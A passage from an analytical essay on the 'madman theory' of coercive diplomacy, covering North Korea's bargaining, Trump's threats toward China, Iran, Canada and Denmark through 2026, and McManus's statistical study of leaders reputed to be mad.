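Later provocations brought North Korea much less. Barack Obama told his advisers that he wanted to "break the cycle of provocation, extortion, and reward". In 2010 a North Korean submarine sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and North Korean artillery shelled an island. South Korea responded by cutting almost all its economic ties with the North. In February 2012 the United States offered 240,000 tonnes of food for a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, but cancelled the offer when North Korea launched a satellite that April. North Korea carried out a third nuclear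 test in early 2013, then declared the Korean armistice void and announced a "state of war" with the South, and it received new sanctions.

North Korea looked no saner in 2013 than in 2007. If its reputation for madness had been the main cause of the earlier concessions, the later threats should have brought more of them. A better explanation is that American officials had learned that payments kept the danger away only briefly, which in the terms of the shopkeeper's rule means that q had risen towards p.

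### Trump and Kim

Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, announced in January 2017 that he was preparing to test an intercontinental missile. Donald Trump, about to take office, wrote on Twitter that a North Korean nuclear missile able to reach the United States "won't happen!" Kim tested two long-range missiles that summer. In August Trump promised "fire and fury like the world has never seen" if North Korea kept threatening the United States, and in September he told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country.

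North Korea responded with threats of its own. Its army threatened to fire missiles into the sea around Guam, an American territory in the Pacific. Kim called Trump a "mentally deranged U.S. dotard", and his foreign minister suggested that North Korea might explode a thermonuclear bomb over the Pacific. North Korea did neither, but it tested what appeared to be a thermonuclear bomb and, in November, a missile that seemed able to reach the whole continental United States.

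The spoken threats accomplished little for either side. Trump demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, but Kim kept testing them. Kim wanted sanctions relief and an end to American hostility, but the United States tightened the sanctions. An analysis on Federal News Network earlier in the year suggested that Washington was now the one rushing to the brink and then backing away, as North Korea's rulers had long done.

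Kim's reputation nearly did him serious harm. H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, argued publicly that "classical deterrence theory" could not apply to a regime as brutal and aggressive as North Korea's. If threats of retaliation cannot restrain a government, the case for attacking it before its missiles are ready becomes stronger. Senator Lindsey Graham said that a war to stop the nuclear threat would be "worth it". McManus would expect this reaction to a leader whose madness seems general and permanent.

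After the November test Kim declared his nuclear programme complete. In his New Year's address he offered to take part in the Winter Olympics in South Korea, whose new president wanted better relations. In March 2018 South Korean officials brought Trump an invitation to meet Kim, and he accepted immediately.

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June. Kim had already paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests and demolished his test site, though he had not allowed technical experts to watch. He now promised to "work toward" complete denuclearisation, in vaguer language than his father's government had used in 2005. Trump announced that he would suspend joint military exercises with South Korea. North Korea apparently continued producing material for bombs.

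At a second summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium. In return, he wanted the United Nations to lift the sanctions it had imposed on the civilian economy in 2016 and 2017. Trump held out for a broader deal, and the two leaders signed nothing. A brief meeting at the Korean border in June and talks in Stockholm in October did not revive the negotiations. The pause in intercontinental missile tests lasted until March 2022.

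Kim's decision to talk after Trump threatened "fire and fury" has several possible explanations. The threat may have frightened him, as Trump's admirers could argue, but China had also begun to enforce sanctions more seriously in the summer of 2017, and Kim had just finished the tests he most needed. He also came to Singapore without having agreed to disarm.

Kim's success is easier to identify. In 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States cancelled its exercises with South Korea, and Obama's administration ignored the offer. In 2018 Trump accepted something close to it. By then Kim had missiles that could apparently reach American cities, and the United States had a new president, who had complained as a candidate that South Korea paid too little for American protection. It is hard to say which change mattered more, but neither explanation requires Trump to have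 believed that Kim was mad.

### North Korea in 2026

Kim now has less need to extract concessions by frightening people. Wertz's history, which Ankit Panda updated in April 2026, puts the arsenal at about 50 assembled warheads, with material for perhaps 90. North Korea sent Russia shells, missiles and troops for the war in Ukraine and received oil, money and technical help. At a party congress in February 2026, Kim said he was ready for "peaceful coexistence or eternal confrontation" with the United States but was not ready to give up his weapons.

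Washington has become the side asking for a meeting. In August Trump, now in his second term, scaled back a military exercise with South Korea, which observers took as a conciliatory gesture. Bahk (2026) reports in *Trump wants another Kim summit, but 3 hurdles stand in way* that Kim did not respond and that North Korea fired about ten short-range missiles. Cole (2026) recounts in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* that Trump then returned from a November trip to Asia without meeting Kim.

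In early December Kim made the first official state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, expects that Trump would have to accept Kim's bombs to get another summit. Anthony Ruggiero, a former American official, told Yonhap in August that Trump might offer "tacit" acceptance, according to The Korea Times' *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026). Trump said on 4 December that he and Kim would be meeting "pretty soon", but The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026) gives no date.

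### Madness, pretence or weakness

Few specialists believe that North Korea's rulers are irrational. Fisher (2016), in *North Korea, Far From Crazy, Is All Too Rational*, cites a 2003 study by the political scientist David Kang, who found that the rulers managed politics at home and abroad with "extreme precision". Victor Cha, who directed Asian affairs on Bush's National Security Council, has also repeatedly argued that they are rational. Fisher adds that irrational states seldom survive for long, though this is weak evidence because a reckless state might have been lucky. Rational leaders can blunder, and Kim seems to have gone to Hanoi without expecting Trump to refuse his offer.

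In 1994 the political scientist Denny Roy wrote that North Korea's reputation as a "crazy state" had worked to its advantage by keeping stronger enemies away, although he thought the image was largely a product of misunderstanding and propaganda. He told Fisher that the regime intentionally makes itself look extremely willing to accept risk. His claim is about how much risk the regime appears willing to take, like the man's limit in the petrol example, and not about an inability to reason. Roy's *North Korea Is Ruthless and Desperate, But Not Crazy* recommends combining financial pressure with repeated promises of better relations if the country disarms, which makes sense only if the government responds to incentives.

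In a later article, Roy considered whether Kim Jong Il, Kim Jong Un's father, needed constant tension to keep domestic support. He found it more plausible that North Korea's provocations served to deter attack and to increase its leverage to obtain payments. In *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008*, Narushige Michishita similarly argues that the country used force in a consistent and calculated way for four decades. This consistency is evidence against the idea that its leaders act on moods, but it could come from either a sincere fear of invasion or a cynical performance.

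The third possibility is that North Korea is a weak but rational state that finds danger useful. Its leaders fear invasion, cannot match their enemies in a long war, and can do terrible damage at the start of one. Fisher argues that they therefore keep the peninsula close to war and leave South Korea and the United States to prevent it. This explanation fits the history best because it accounts for why North Korea had leverage before it had a nuclear arsenal, and why that leverage always worked better for preventing an attack than for getting money.

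*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) gives a general reason for this difference. It argues that compellent threats are more likely to work when the threatener could seize the thing in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. North Korea could not seize a pair of reactors from the Americans, and it would probably have been destroyed in a war. The theory predicts that its demands would usually fail, and most of them did. It did better in 1994 and 2007, when it offered to stop making plutonium in return. But the paper's data end in 2001, so they cannot show what North Korea's own bombs have added.

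The concessions themselves have different causes.

| Concession | What probably mattered most | What seeming mad may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of American nuclear weapons, 1991 | Washington's wider reductions and its wish for inspections | Very little |
| Oil and reactors, 1994 | The plutonium programme and the cost of a war near Seoul | Some fear of how North Korea would react to sanctions |
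| Fuel oil and the $25 million, 2007 | The wish to halt plutonium production after a successful test | No clear effect |
| Suspended exercises, 2018 | Long-range missiles and Trump's own wishes | Perhaps some urgency, but also talk of a first strike |

North Korea's reputation for madness more plausibly helped deter attacks, as Roy suggested, than won any of these concessions. Even the deterrent effect is hard to test, because North Korea has had artillery within range of Seoul for as long as outsiders have called it crazy, and the artillery alone would have given a cautious enemy enough reason not to attack.

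## Trump's open use of unpredictability since 2025

Nixon and Kissinger delivered their warnings in private and hid the nuclear alert from the American public. Donald Trump makes his threats often and in public, so foreign governments can compare what he says with what he does next. He has also been open about the method. In 2017 his trade negotiator, Robert Lighthizer, proposed giving South Korea 30 days to make concessions. According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Trump reportedly told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

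Washington Monthly (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the secret of a really good tweet is "just the right amount of crazy". Someone who can choose the right amount is in control of himself, so the remark gives opponents a reason not to take his apparent craziness seriously.

### The tariff threats of 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most of America's trading partners. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the other side should not know where the United States would end up. He called this "strategic uncertainty", which *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) treats as another name for the madman theory. The tariffs would also hurt Americans, so other governments had reason to doubt that Trump would keep them in place. The Yale Budget Lab estimated that they could cost the average American household almost $5,000 that year.

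The European Union, Vietnam and Israel quickly offered to lower their barriers to American goods. But markets fell, and Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days before he had reached any agreement. He explained that people were getting "a little bit yippy". Britain later made small concessions to Washington in a deal.

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in steps to 145%, and China retaliated by matching each step, according to Daalder's *They Have Trump's Number* (2026). In May the United States cut the rate to 30%, though Responsible Statecraft notes that it had not yet received any specific, substantive concession in return. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, attributes the retreat to nervous bond investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026) instead emphasises China's threat to cut off critical minerals. Both explanations imply that Trump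 cared about the economic harm the dispute could do to the United States.

### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Trump predicted a war of four to five weeks. His aims included destroying Iran's missiles and stopping it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20% of the world's oil had passed. Price (2026) points out in *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* that reopening the strait then became one of Trump's main demands, although it had been open when he started the war.

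On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal. The same day, the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and Iran said it would open the strait. This looks more like a success for the madman strategy than any other episode of the war, but Pakistan had already been carrying proposals between the two sides, and Washington had reportedly been pressing it to arrange a truce. Within two days, Iran was again stopping ships.

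Peace talks in Pakistan failed, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. In June Trump signed an interim agreement in which both sides made concessions. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions, which immediately allowed Iran to sell its oil freely (ABC News, *Is an Iran deal 'over' and war back on?*, 2026). Fighting resumed in early July, and Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

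In early August, Trump threatened strikes bigger than any since the Second World War, then called them off. Spetalnick (2026), in *Trump's Iran dilemma*, saw that week's mix of threats and diplomacy as a sign that Trump was struggling to get out of the war. By the end of the month he was relying mainly on economic pressure. He threatened force again in October after Tehran rejected his latest response to a peace proposal, according to The National's *Trump threatens renewed military action against Iran* (2026). In mid-November, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described frozen talks, a continuing blockade and two governments that each expected its position to improve with time.

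American and Israeli bombing badly damaged Iran's armed forces. The threats achieved much less, obtaining only a brief reopening of the strait and a promise about uranium. In late August there was still no sign that Iran had kept that promise.

### The trade conflict with Canada

In July 2026, Trump's administration announced steep new tariffs on some Canadian products. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Trump agreed to intensify their negotiations, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he and Trump agreed to ramp up trade talks* (2026). By August, Trump was threatening a 50% tariff on $20 billion worth of goods, according to CBS News' *U.S., Canada in last-minute talks to head off steep new U.S. tariffs*. CTV News' *Trump extends tariff deadline as Canada, U.S. attempt to hammer out deal* (2026) reported that he then gave the negotiators three more days.

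Canada walked out of trade talks with the United States. *It's a Mad World* (Zeitzoff, 2026) describes extraordinary demands from Washington on issues from trucking to the status of the French language, as well as Trump's repeated calls to annex Canada. The American tariffs took effect, and on 22 August Carney announced retaliatory tariffs, saying "You're at war when you get attacked." Even the opposition Conservatives supported the decision to walk out, but they wanted to know what Washington had offered (CTV News, *Conservatives ask Carney to release U.S. trade offer details*, 2026).

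In September the United States and Canada put new tariffs on tens of billions of dollars' worth of goods, as CTV News' *Carney bolsters plan to ‘build here’* (2026) reported. The two leaders were still talking on 1 November, when Carney described a "good conversation" with Trump, according to CNA's *Canada's Carney hails 'good conversation' on trade with Trump* (2026).

Trump carried out his tariff threat against Canada. His reputation for backing down may have encouraged Carney to refuse, but Carney kept refusing after the tariffs took effect.

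### Greenland

Trump had more success with Denmark, which is responsible for Greenland's defence. Shortly before taking office in January 2025, he said the United States could use military force or economic coercion to take the island. He later told Congress that "one way or the other, we're going to get it". In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets American forces expand their presence there. *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (Deni, 2026) uses the case to question the common view that coercing allies doesn't work.

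Trump had demanded ownership of Greenland, and he got more room for American troops, who already had a base there. That was still a real gain, and his threats probably made the matter more urgent for Denmark. By the time Denmark signed, Trump had also attacked Iran and removed Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, so Danish officials could not safely assume that he never used force. But there is no way to know how much Denmark would have given a president who had simply asked.

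### The case that the approach works

James Boys, the historian whose book Freedman reviewed, defends the logic of Trump's approach in *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He credits it with several first-term results, including the USMCA trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that replaced NAFTA, new trade terms with Japan and South Korea, and higher military spending by NATO allies. He also points out that Trump has carried out many of his threats, so nobody can be certain that the next one is a bluff. Trump imposed sweeping tariffs, bombed Iran's nuclear sites and withheld support from Ukraine, each time after people had assumed he was bluffing.

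This is a good answer to the claim that Trump only talks. But Boys adds that Trump was acting on views he had held for decades. If so, an observer who took those views seriously could have predicted the tariffs without thinking him mad. Tariffs that he wanted to impose anyway also don't show that threatening tariffs brings concessions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is another obvious explanation for NATO's spending.

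Boys sees serious weaknesses in the strategy. An opponent may call the bluff, or may believe the threat and attack first. An opponent who thinks a leader is really mad also has little reason to expect negotiations with him to achieve anything. Boys expects the strategy to become harder to sustain as Trump's term runs out and his behaviour becomes more predictable.

### Threats that he withdraws

Seitz and Talmadge argue that people will believe a leader is mad only if he consistently disregards costs. Trump softened his tariffs when markets fell, and he said publicly that the trade war with China was unsustainable at its current level. Seitz and Talmadge conclude that he is acquiring a reputation as reckless but sensitive to costs. Some people on Wall Street reportedly call the pattern TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Daalder counts thirteen threats by Trump to escalate against Iran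 and says he backed down from all of them.

The shopkeeper can learn from a record like this. Suppose the man who threatens to burn her shop has already threatened some of her neighbours, all of whom refused to pay. She began with no idea how often he carries out his threats, and as far as she knows the visits were all alike. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives her estimate. If he has made n threats and carried out s of them, the chance that he will carry out the next one is

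(s + 1) / (n + 2)

| Neighbours who refused (n) | Fires (s) | Chance of a fire if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 10% |
| 13 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 14 | 1 | 12.5% |

If he demands $100,000, her critical risk is 10%, and she should refuse once nine neighbours have refused without a fire. If he demands $10,000, her critical risk is 1%, and she should still pay after thirteen empty threats, as long as paying keeps her safe. Repeated bluffing therefore makes large demands fail long before small ones. This may partly explain why Trump could get modest trade concessions from some governments but failed to get Iran to give up its nuclear programme.

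One fire on the fourteenth visit raises her estimate to 12.5% and makes the larger demand effective again. Daalder's count leaves out both the attack that began the war and the American strikes on Iran in July, so Iran's leaders had more reason for fear than thirteen empty threats alone would have given them.

Governments can also learn what conditions make a leader back down, which is more useful than knowing how often he does. CFR attributes Trump's retreats over Iran to a shortage of the interceptor missiles needed to protect American bases and allies from Iranian retaliation. An Iranian planner who knew about the shortage could expect restraint until the stocks recovered, whatever he thought of Trump's state of mind. The New York Times wrote that the tariff dispute had taught Xi Jinping, China's leader, that Trump "has a pain point". Fortune (2026) argues that repeated bluster and retreat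 make a leader more predictable, and that Iran, Russia and China expect volatility anyway.

Daalder concludes that governments should retaliate against Trump and never give in. China's experience supports him, but Canada's is less encouraging, because Canada retaliated within a day or so and ended up in a wider trade war.

### Promises that targets do not trust

Canada had unusually good reason to expect more trouble after conceding. It agreed to replace NAFTA with the USMCA in Trump's first term, but he reopened the dispute in his second, even though he had negotiated the USMCA himself. Boys counts that agreement as a success for the madman approach, while Seitz and Talmadge see it as a reason for Canada not to make another. Both can be right, because a threat can win one concession and make the next harder to get.

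Seitz and Talmadge also think that Trump's demands were too vague. At different times he justified his measures against Canada by citing its low military spending, its failure to stop fentanyl smugglers and its trading practices. A Canadian government that wanted to give in could not tell which concession would end the dispute. Hanoi faced a similar problem in 1964. Vagueness raises q in the shopkeeper's rule, because a target that concedes the wrong thing remains in danger.

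Assurance also mattered to Iran. In March, it rejected an American proposal to end the war and asked for guarantees against future American and Israeli attacks. In April, Hossein Shariatmadari, a hardline newspaper editor, argued that the United States would use any ceasefire to prepare for its next round of strikes. Trump later strengthened such critics' case by saying that the June agreement "isn't worth the paper it's written on", according to Salem and Karimi in *Trump's blockade pushes Iran toward military escalation*. The United States distrusted Iran too, because Iran kept attacking ships.

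Even friendly governments could not be sure of escaping Trump's threats. In mid-August, he threatened to bomb Oman, an American partner that had been negotiating with Iran over the strait, if it "gets in the way".

### Targets that would rather bear the cost

Meeting some demands would hurt a target so much that it will refuse even when it believes the threat and trusts the promise. Iran has suffered badly for refusing. Middle East Forum's *Trump’s Stalemate With Iran Looks Set to Limp On* reports that Iran's economy will probably shrink by 5.4% in the coming year, that inflation is nearing 90% and that petrol is scarce. The forum is an advocacy group that favours a hard line on Iran, but it too concludes that the pressure is not enough to make Tehran give up the strait.

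Tehran's choice is easier to understand if c includes control of the strait, which is Iran's best means of hurting the United States and its allies. Surrendering it would leave Iran more exposed to a later attack. Iran's leaders had also lived through weeks of bombing and seen the regime survive the killing of its supreme leader, so a threat of more bombing was less likely to frighten them. According to a former Iranian diplomat whom Daalder cites, Iranian officials answered Trump's threat to their power supply with "If you strike, we strike."

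The threatened damage to Canada was much smaller. If it had lost every sale of the $20 billion in goods that Trump first threatened, the loss would have been less than 1% of its annual output. But the demands touched its language policy and came from a president who talked of annexing the country. The Conservatives' support also meant that Carney risked little politically by refusing. He could expect giving in to hurt him more at home than a trade war would, at least at first.

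The three explanations apply to each country to different degrees. China had the clearest evidence that Trump would retreat, Canada had the best reason to distrust a deal, and Iran stood to lose the most by conceding. A leader who wanted to do better would need a different remedy in each case. Carrying out more threats might have made China take them more seriously, but it would not have made Trump's promises more reliable or reduced what Iran would lose by conceding.

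### Fear, motive and power

The political scientist Daniel Drezner thinks that Trump is losing the fear on which his power rested. *Trump's threats just got a brutal reality check* (Burris) summarises a post that Drezner published in September 2026, just after Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Canada and the European Union if they formed a trade alliance. Drezner replied that "no one believes" Trump can or will do this to Europe. *The Trump Administration Strategy Fail* (Drezner, 2026) argues that the administration has no idea what it is doing in either Iran or Canada.

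He is surely right about the trade threat, since carrying it out would have been ruinous for the United States too. His wider claim rests partly on polls of Americans, which are poor evidence of what people in Copenhagen or Beijing fear. The agreement on Greenland came within days of his post. Unpopularity can still weaken threats indirectly, because foreign governments may doubt that an unpopular president can sustain an expensive policy.

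It is also unclear whether Trump has been following a madman strategy. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump embraces 'Great Equivocator' role sending mixed signals* that former aides describe his reversals as "optionality", meaning that he keeps several choices open. Deepak Malhotra, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, finds this implausible. If the reversals are not deliberate, these episodes are weaker evidence of how well a deliberate performance would work, but they remain relevant to perceived madness, which does not depend on his intentions.

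American power could also explain nearly every concession. Seitz and Talmadge attribute Britain's trade concessions mainly to the size of the American economy. An Associated Press analysis that WTOP carried in June contrasts Iran with Venezuela and Cuba, which had no bargaining chip as effective as the Strait of Hormuz and suffered badly under American oil blockades. Governments that could do little harm to the United States often made concessions, while China and Iran, which could do a lot, mostly did not. A calm president making the same threats might have gotten similar results. Canada fits this pattern less well, because it refused even though it depends far more on American trade than the United States does on Canadian trade.

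Other scholars had asked why Trump would start a trade war with Canada, a close friend, when a war was under way and inflation was already a problem. Some had wondered whether his behaviour makes the usual theories of international politics useless. Zeitzoff thinks the theories still hold and that the problem is measurement. Researchers usually model rational leaders as pursuing money and political power because they can estimate these, but leaders also care about status, grievances and their legacy. A president who values humiliating a rival may be acting consistently on preferences that nobody has measured.

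That is plausible, and it resembles McManus's point that opponents may call extreme preferences mad. But if a researcher can explain any decision afterwards by supposing the leader had some unmeasured reason for wanting it, no decision can count against the theory. Zeitzoff reports a similar complaint that many predictions in older psychological portraits of leaders could not have been proved false. To avoid this problem, a researcher would have to find out what Danish, Chinese or Iranian officials thought of Trump's judgement before each threat, and then check whether those who thought him maddest conceded most.

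## What statistics show about leaders thought to be mad

McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) was the first test of the madman theory on a large number of cases. She scored leaders around the world for perceived madness in each year from 1986 to 2010, using newspapers to see which leaders people were calling crazy, because there is no record of what officials privately thought of every foreign leader before every dispute. She then examined whether a reputation for madness protected leaders from challenges, and whether other countries resisted less when these leaders issued the challenge.

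The study first appeared online in December 2019. McManus later found that she had miscoded one variable, the challenger's share of the two countries' combined military capabilities. All the main calculations used it, so her corrigendum, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020), replaced the main results and most of the appendix tables. Most of her conclusions held, but one reversed.

### Turning newspapers into a score

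McManus's research assistants searched a database of major English-language publications for the words "leader", "president" or "prime minister" within five words of "crazy", "insane" or "irrational". According to the *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*, they kept passages that described a country's current leader, his decisions or his government in these terms. They left out denials that a leader was irrational, leaders' descriptions of themselves, and comments on how a speech had sounded. The search also found "unpredictable" and "erratic", but McManus treated unpredictability as a separate reputation.

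The passages counted include a June 1994 *Sunday Times* report that some officials thought Kim Il Sung was insane, and a February 1991 *Globe and Mail* article that quoted the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, calling Saddam Hussein "this crazy man".

McManus divided each count by the number of articles she would expect about an average leader of the same country, given its region, income and other characteristics. Otherwise, American presidents would have looked the maddest, because newspapers write about them the most. Leading the United States added about 45,000 articles a year to the expected number. She didn't divide by a leader's actual coverage, because a leader who attracted attention by seeming mad would then have received a lower score.

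Most leaders scored zero. McManus called the top 15% of scores above zero strong reputations and the rest slight. Saddam had a strong reputation in six years and a slight one in four. But Tony Blair of Britain and John Howard of Australia each had a slight reputation in nine years, so a slight score may mean little more than that a few critics had called a leader's policies crazy.

### Leaders who seemed mad attracted more challenges

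McManus first tested general deterrence, which means discouraging other countries from starting a dispute at all. Each of her 62,384 observations was a pair of countries in a single year, with one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. The sample was mostly limited to pairs with a realistic chance of conflict. She recorded whether the challenger started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force, which happened in about 0.7% of observations.

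Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were nearly six times as likely to become targets in disputes as leaders with no such reputation, the opposite of what we would expect if perceived madness frightened challengers away. This estimate controls for both countries' military power, the distance between them, whether they were democracies, and how many disputes each leader had recently started. A slight reputation had a much smaller effect, which McManus originally put at 1.4 times the usual risk.

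The finding for strong reputations held when McManus excluded American newspapers or English-speaking Western countries, ignored quotations, averaged reputations over ten years, or looked only at disputes in which people died. It counts against Roy's suggestion that looking crazy helped protect North Korea, at least as a general rule for other leaders.

It is harder to tell whether the reputation caused the challenges. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, which gave newspapers a reason to call him crazy and foreign governments a reason to confront him. The online appendix shows that leaders who had recently started more disputes, or had been in office longer, were more likely to have strong reputations for madness.

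McManus tried to separate the effect of a reputation for madness from that of past aggression. Besides adjusting for the number of recent disputes each leader had been in, she matched leaders by whether their country was Western, whether it had been in more than two disputes in the previous five years, whether one person dominated the regime, whether they were former rebels, and roughly how long they had ruled. The effect of a strong reputation shrank by about a quarter but remained large.

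These comparisons can't rule out the problem, because a count of disputes gives the invasion of Kuwait the same weight as a border incident. Saddam also appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the result, although no single observation had much influence. Most of the other eight involve Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia or one of the Kims. The United States and its allies had plenty of reasons to confront these men, whether or not newspapers described them as mad. The study is therefore good evidence that a strong reputation for madness doesn't keep challengers away, but weaker evidence that it attracts them.

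### Their own challenges met more resistance

The second test measures something closer to what Nixon wanted from the madman strategy. McManus examined 759 disputes that had already begun and recorded whether the target responded with its own threat, display or use of force. Targets did so in 42% of the disputes. They were about 40% more likely to do so when the challenger had a strong reputation for madness, which raises the chance to a little under 60%.

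However, leaders with strong reputations started only about 15 of the 759 disputes. A resistance rate of 42% would mean resistance in about six of those 15 disputes, and a rate of 59% would mean about nine. The finding therefore depends on roughly three extra cases, and it is much less stable than the deterrence result. The table shows the results when McManus changed the test. A positive number means more resistance to leaders with strong reputations, and "clear" means the effect is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

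| Version of the test | Effect of a strong reputation | Is the effect clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.44 | Yes |
| "Strong" means the top 5% of scores | 0.67 | Yes |
| "Strong" means the top 20% of scores | 0.25 | No |
| Quotations left out | 0.22 | No |
| Reputation averaged over five years | 0.07 | No |
| Reputation averaged over ten years | −0.06 | No |
| Only disputes in which the challenger wanted to change the status quo | −0.31 | No |

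Quotations may matter because politicians have their own reasons for calling an enemy irrational. A prime minister who expects to resist a foreign leader may call that leader crazy to win support for doing so. In that case, the decision to resist would create some of the leader's reputation for madness, rather than the reputation leading to the decision.

Averages over five or ten years also cast doubt on the main result, which uses a leader's score from the year before the dispute. If a lasting reputation for madness provoked resistance, those averages should have predicted it too. A score from a single year may partly reflect a quarrel already under way.

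The last row matters most for compellence, because a leader who wants to change the status quo is usually demanding something, as Hitler was in 1938. In these disputes, McManus found no clear evidence that a strong reputation for madness either hurt or helped. The 491 disputes left in that version must have included only a handful of such leaders.

McManus's findings also changed between a working paper and the published article. In the working paper, the data on resistance gave the madman theory some support, as she reported early in Trump's first term in LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*. In the published article, strong reputations for madness were harmful. The data include so few challengers who seemed mad that modest changes in method can change the result.

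### When no response means no concession

McManus treats the absence of a military response as a sign that the challenger did well. This is reasonable when few better records exist, but it counts a government that ignores the threat the same as one that gives in.

One of her own checks, which added a measure of whether each leader had recently bluffed, illustrates the difficulty. A leader counted as having bluffed if he had threatened or displayed force without using it or getting what he wanted. Leaders who had recently bluffed met somewhat less resistance than others, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their targets may have learned that they could safely do nothing, since failed bluffs are unlikely to make a leader more frightening.

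In the same regressions, a leader with a strong reputation for madness was only about half as likely as a leader with no such reputation to respond with force when another country challenged him. There were about 50 of these disputes. Many of the challengers were probably much stronger countries, and McManus's measures of power may not fully allow for this. But one would expect a leader who gave no thought to consequences to hit back more often.

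### Why a frightening leader might meet more resistance

McManus blames poor assurance for the harm in crisis bargaining. In the shopkeeper's terms, a reputation for madness raises q as well as p. According to the abstract of *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a CEIBS talk from Trump's second term, the problem is worst when the reputation is very strong.

Her explanation draws on a model from Kydd and McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), which identifies when a coercer needs assurances as well as threats. In the model, threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A threat can win the threatener a better settlement within that range by raising the minimum it appears willing to accept.

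Suppose countries A and B are dividing territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking all of it, but fighting would inflict losses worth 10 on each side. Each can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war and would accept any division that gives it at least 40. If B believes that A wouldn't mind its losses at all, B must offer A at least 50 to keep the peace. Seeming mad has then gained A up to 10 without A having to promise anything.

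Kydd and McManus find that assurances are necessary when the two sides would otherwise go to war. This can happen because they place too little value on any compromise, or because power is shifting between them. A concession can itself shift power. Suppose A demands a strip of land that would leave B with territory worth 45. B expects only 40 from war, so it should agree if A will demand nothing more. But the strip contains B's border fortifications, and losing them would cut B's chance of winning a war from 50% to 30%. B could then expect only 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so A could make further demands that leave B with about 20.

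If B thinks there is a probability r that A will do this, the value of conceding is

45(1 − r) + 20r = 45 − 25r

Fighting now is worth 40, so B should concede only if r is below 20%. A more frightening threat doesn't help A if it also convinces B that A will always want more. The Sudetenland, one of the two cases that Kydd and McManus discuss, contained much of Czechoslovakia's border defences. Hitler falsely promised that he wanted nothing else, which lowered Chamberlain's estimate of r. A leader with a general reputation for madness would have had more trouble making that promise believable.

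*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a powerful country can easily carry out its threats, but its power makes its promises of restraint harder to believe. It therefore needs a reputation for leaving others alone once they have complied, and a leader whom people think mad is unlikely to have one.

### The finding that reversed

If poor assurance is the problem, a reputation for madness should do more harm to powerful leaders, who could do more damage by breaking their promises. McManus tested this by checking whether the effect depended on the challenger's share of the two countries' combined military capabilities, which was the variable she had miscoded.

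The table applies her original and corrected estimates to a dispute in which the target would otherwise have a 42% chance of resisting.

| Challenger's share of capabilities | Slight reputation, original estimate | Slight reputation, corrected | Strong reputation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 15% | 38% |
| 40% | 36% | 22% | 48% |
| 80% | 7% | 39% | 68% |

In the original results, a slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders of powerful countries and hurt leaders of weak ones. In the corrected results, a slight reputation reduces resistance when the challenger holds less than about 40% of the two countries' combined capabilities, and has no clear effect above that share. A strong reputation has little effect for leaders of weak countries and becomes more harmful as the country's relative power grows.

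The corrected pattern fits the assurance explanation better. A weak country is less able to make more demands later, so its target can give in with less fear of them. A leader would still need to be careful in using the finding, because only about 90 of the disputes had a challenger with a slight reputation for madness, and some of those challengers led powerful countries. The category also includes leaders like Howard and Blair, so it isn't obvious that the benefit, if real, comes from looking mad.

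The deterrence results fit the explanation less well. If other countries challenged mad-seeming leaders because they feared what those leaders would do later, they should have worried most about the powerful ones. But in the corrected results, being seen as mad increases the risk of a challenge most when the leader's country is weak compared with the challenger, though this pattern is statistically clear only for slight reputations for madness. McManus suggests that distrust may matter more between countries already in conflict. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that strong countries may challenge weak leaders they dislike because doing so carries little risk, and politicians and journalists in those countries may also be quick to call such leaders crazy.

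### Treaties with leaders thought to be mad

If governments worry about what a mad-seeming leader will do after they concede, they might try to get his promise in writing. A later study used McManus's scores to test this idea by looking at nonaggression pacts, in which countries promise not to use force against each other. Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam's Iraq in 1989. Iraq invaded Kuwait a year later, and Saudi Arabia joined the coalition against Iraq.

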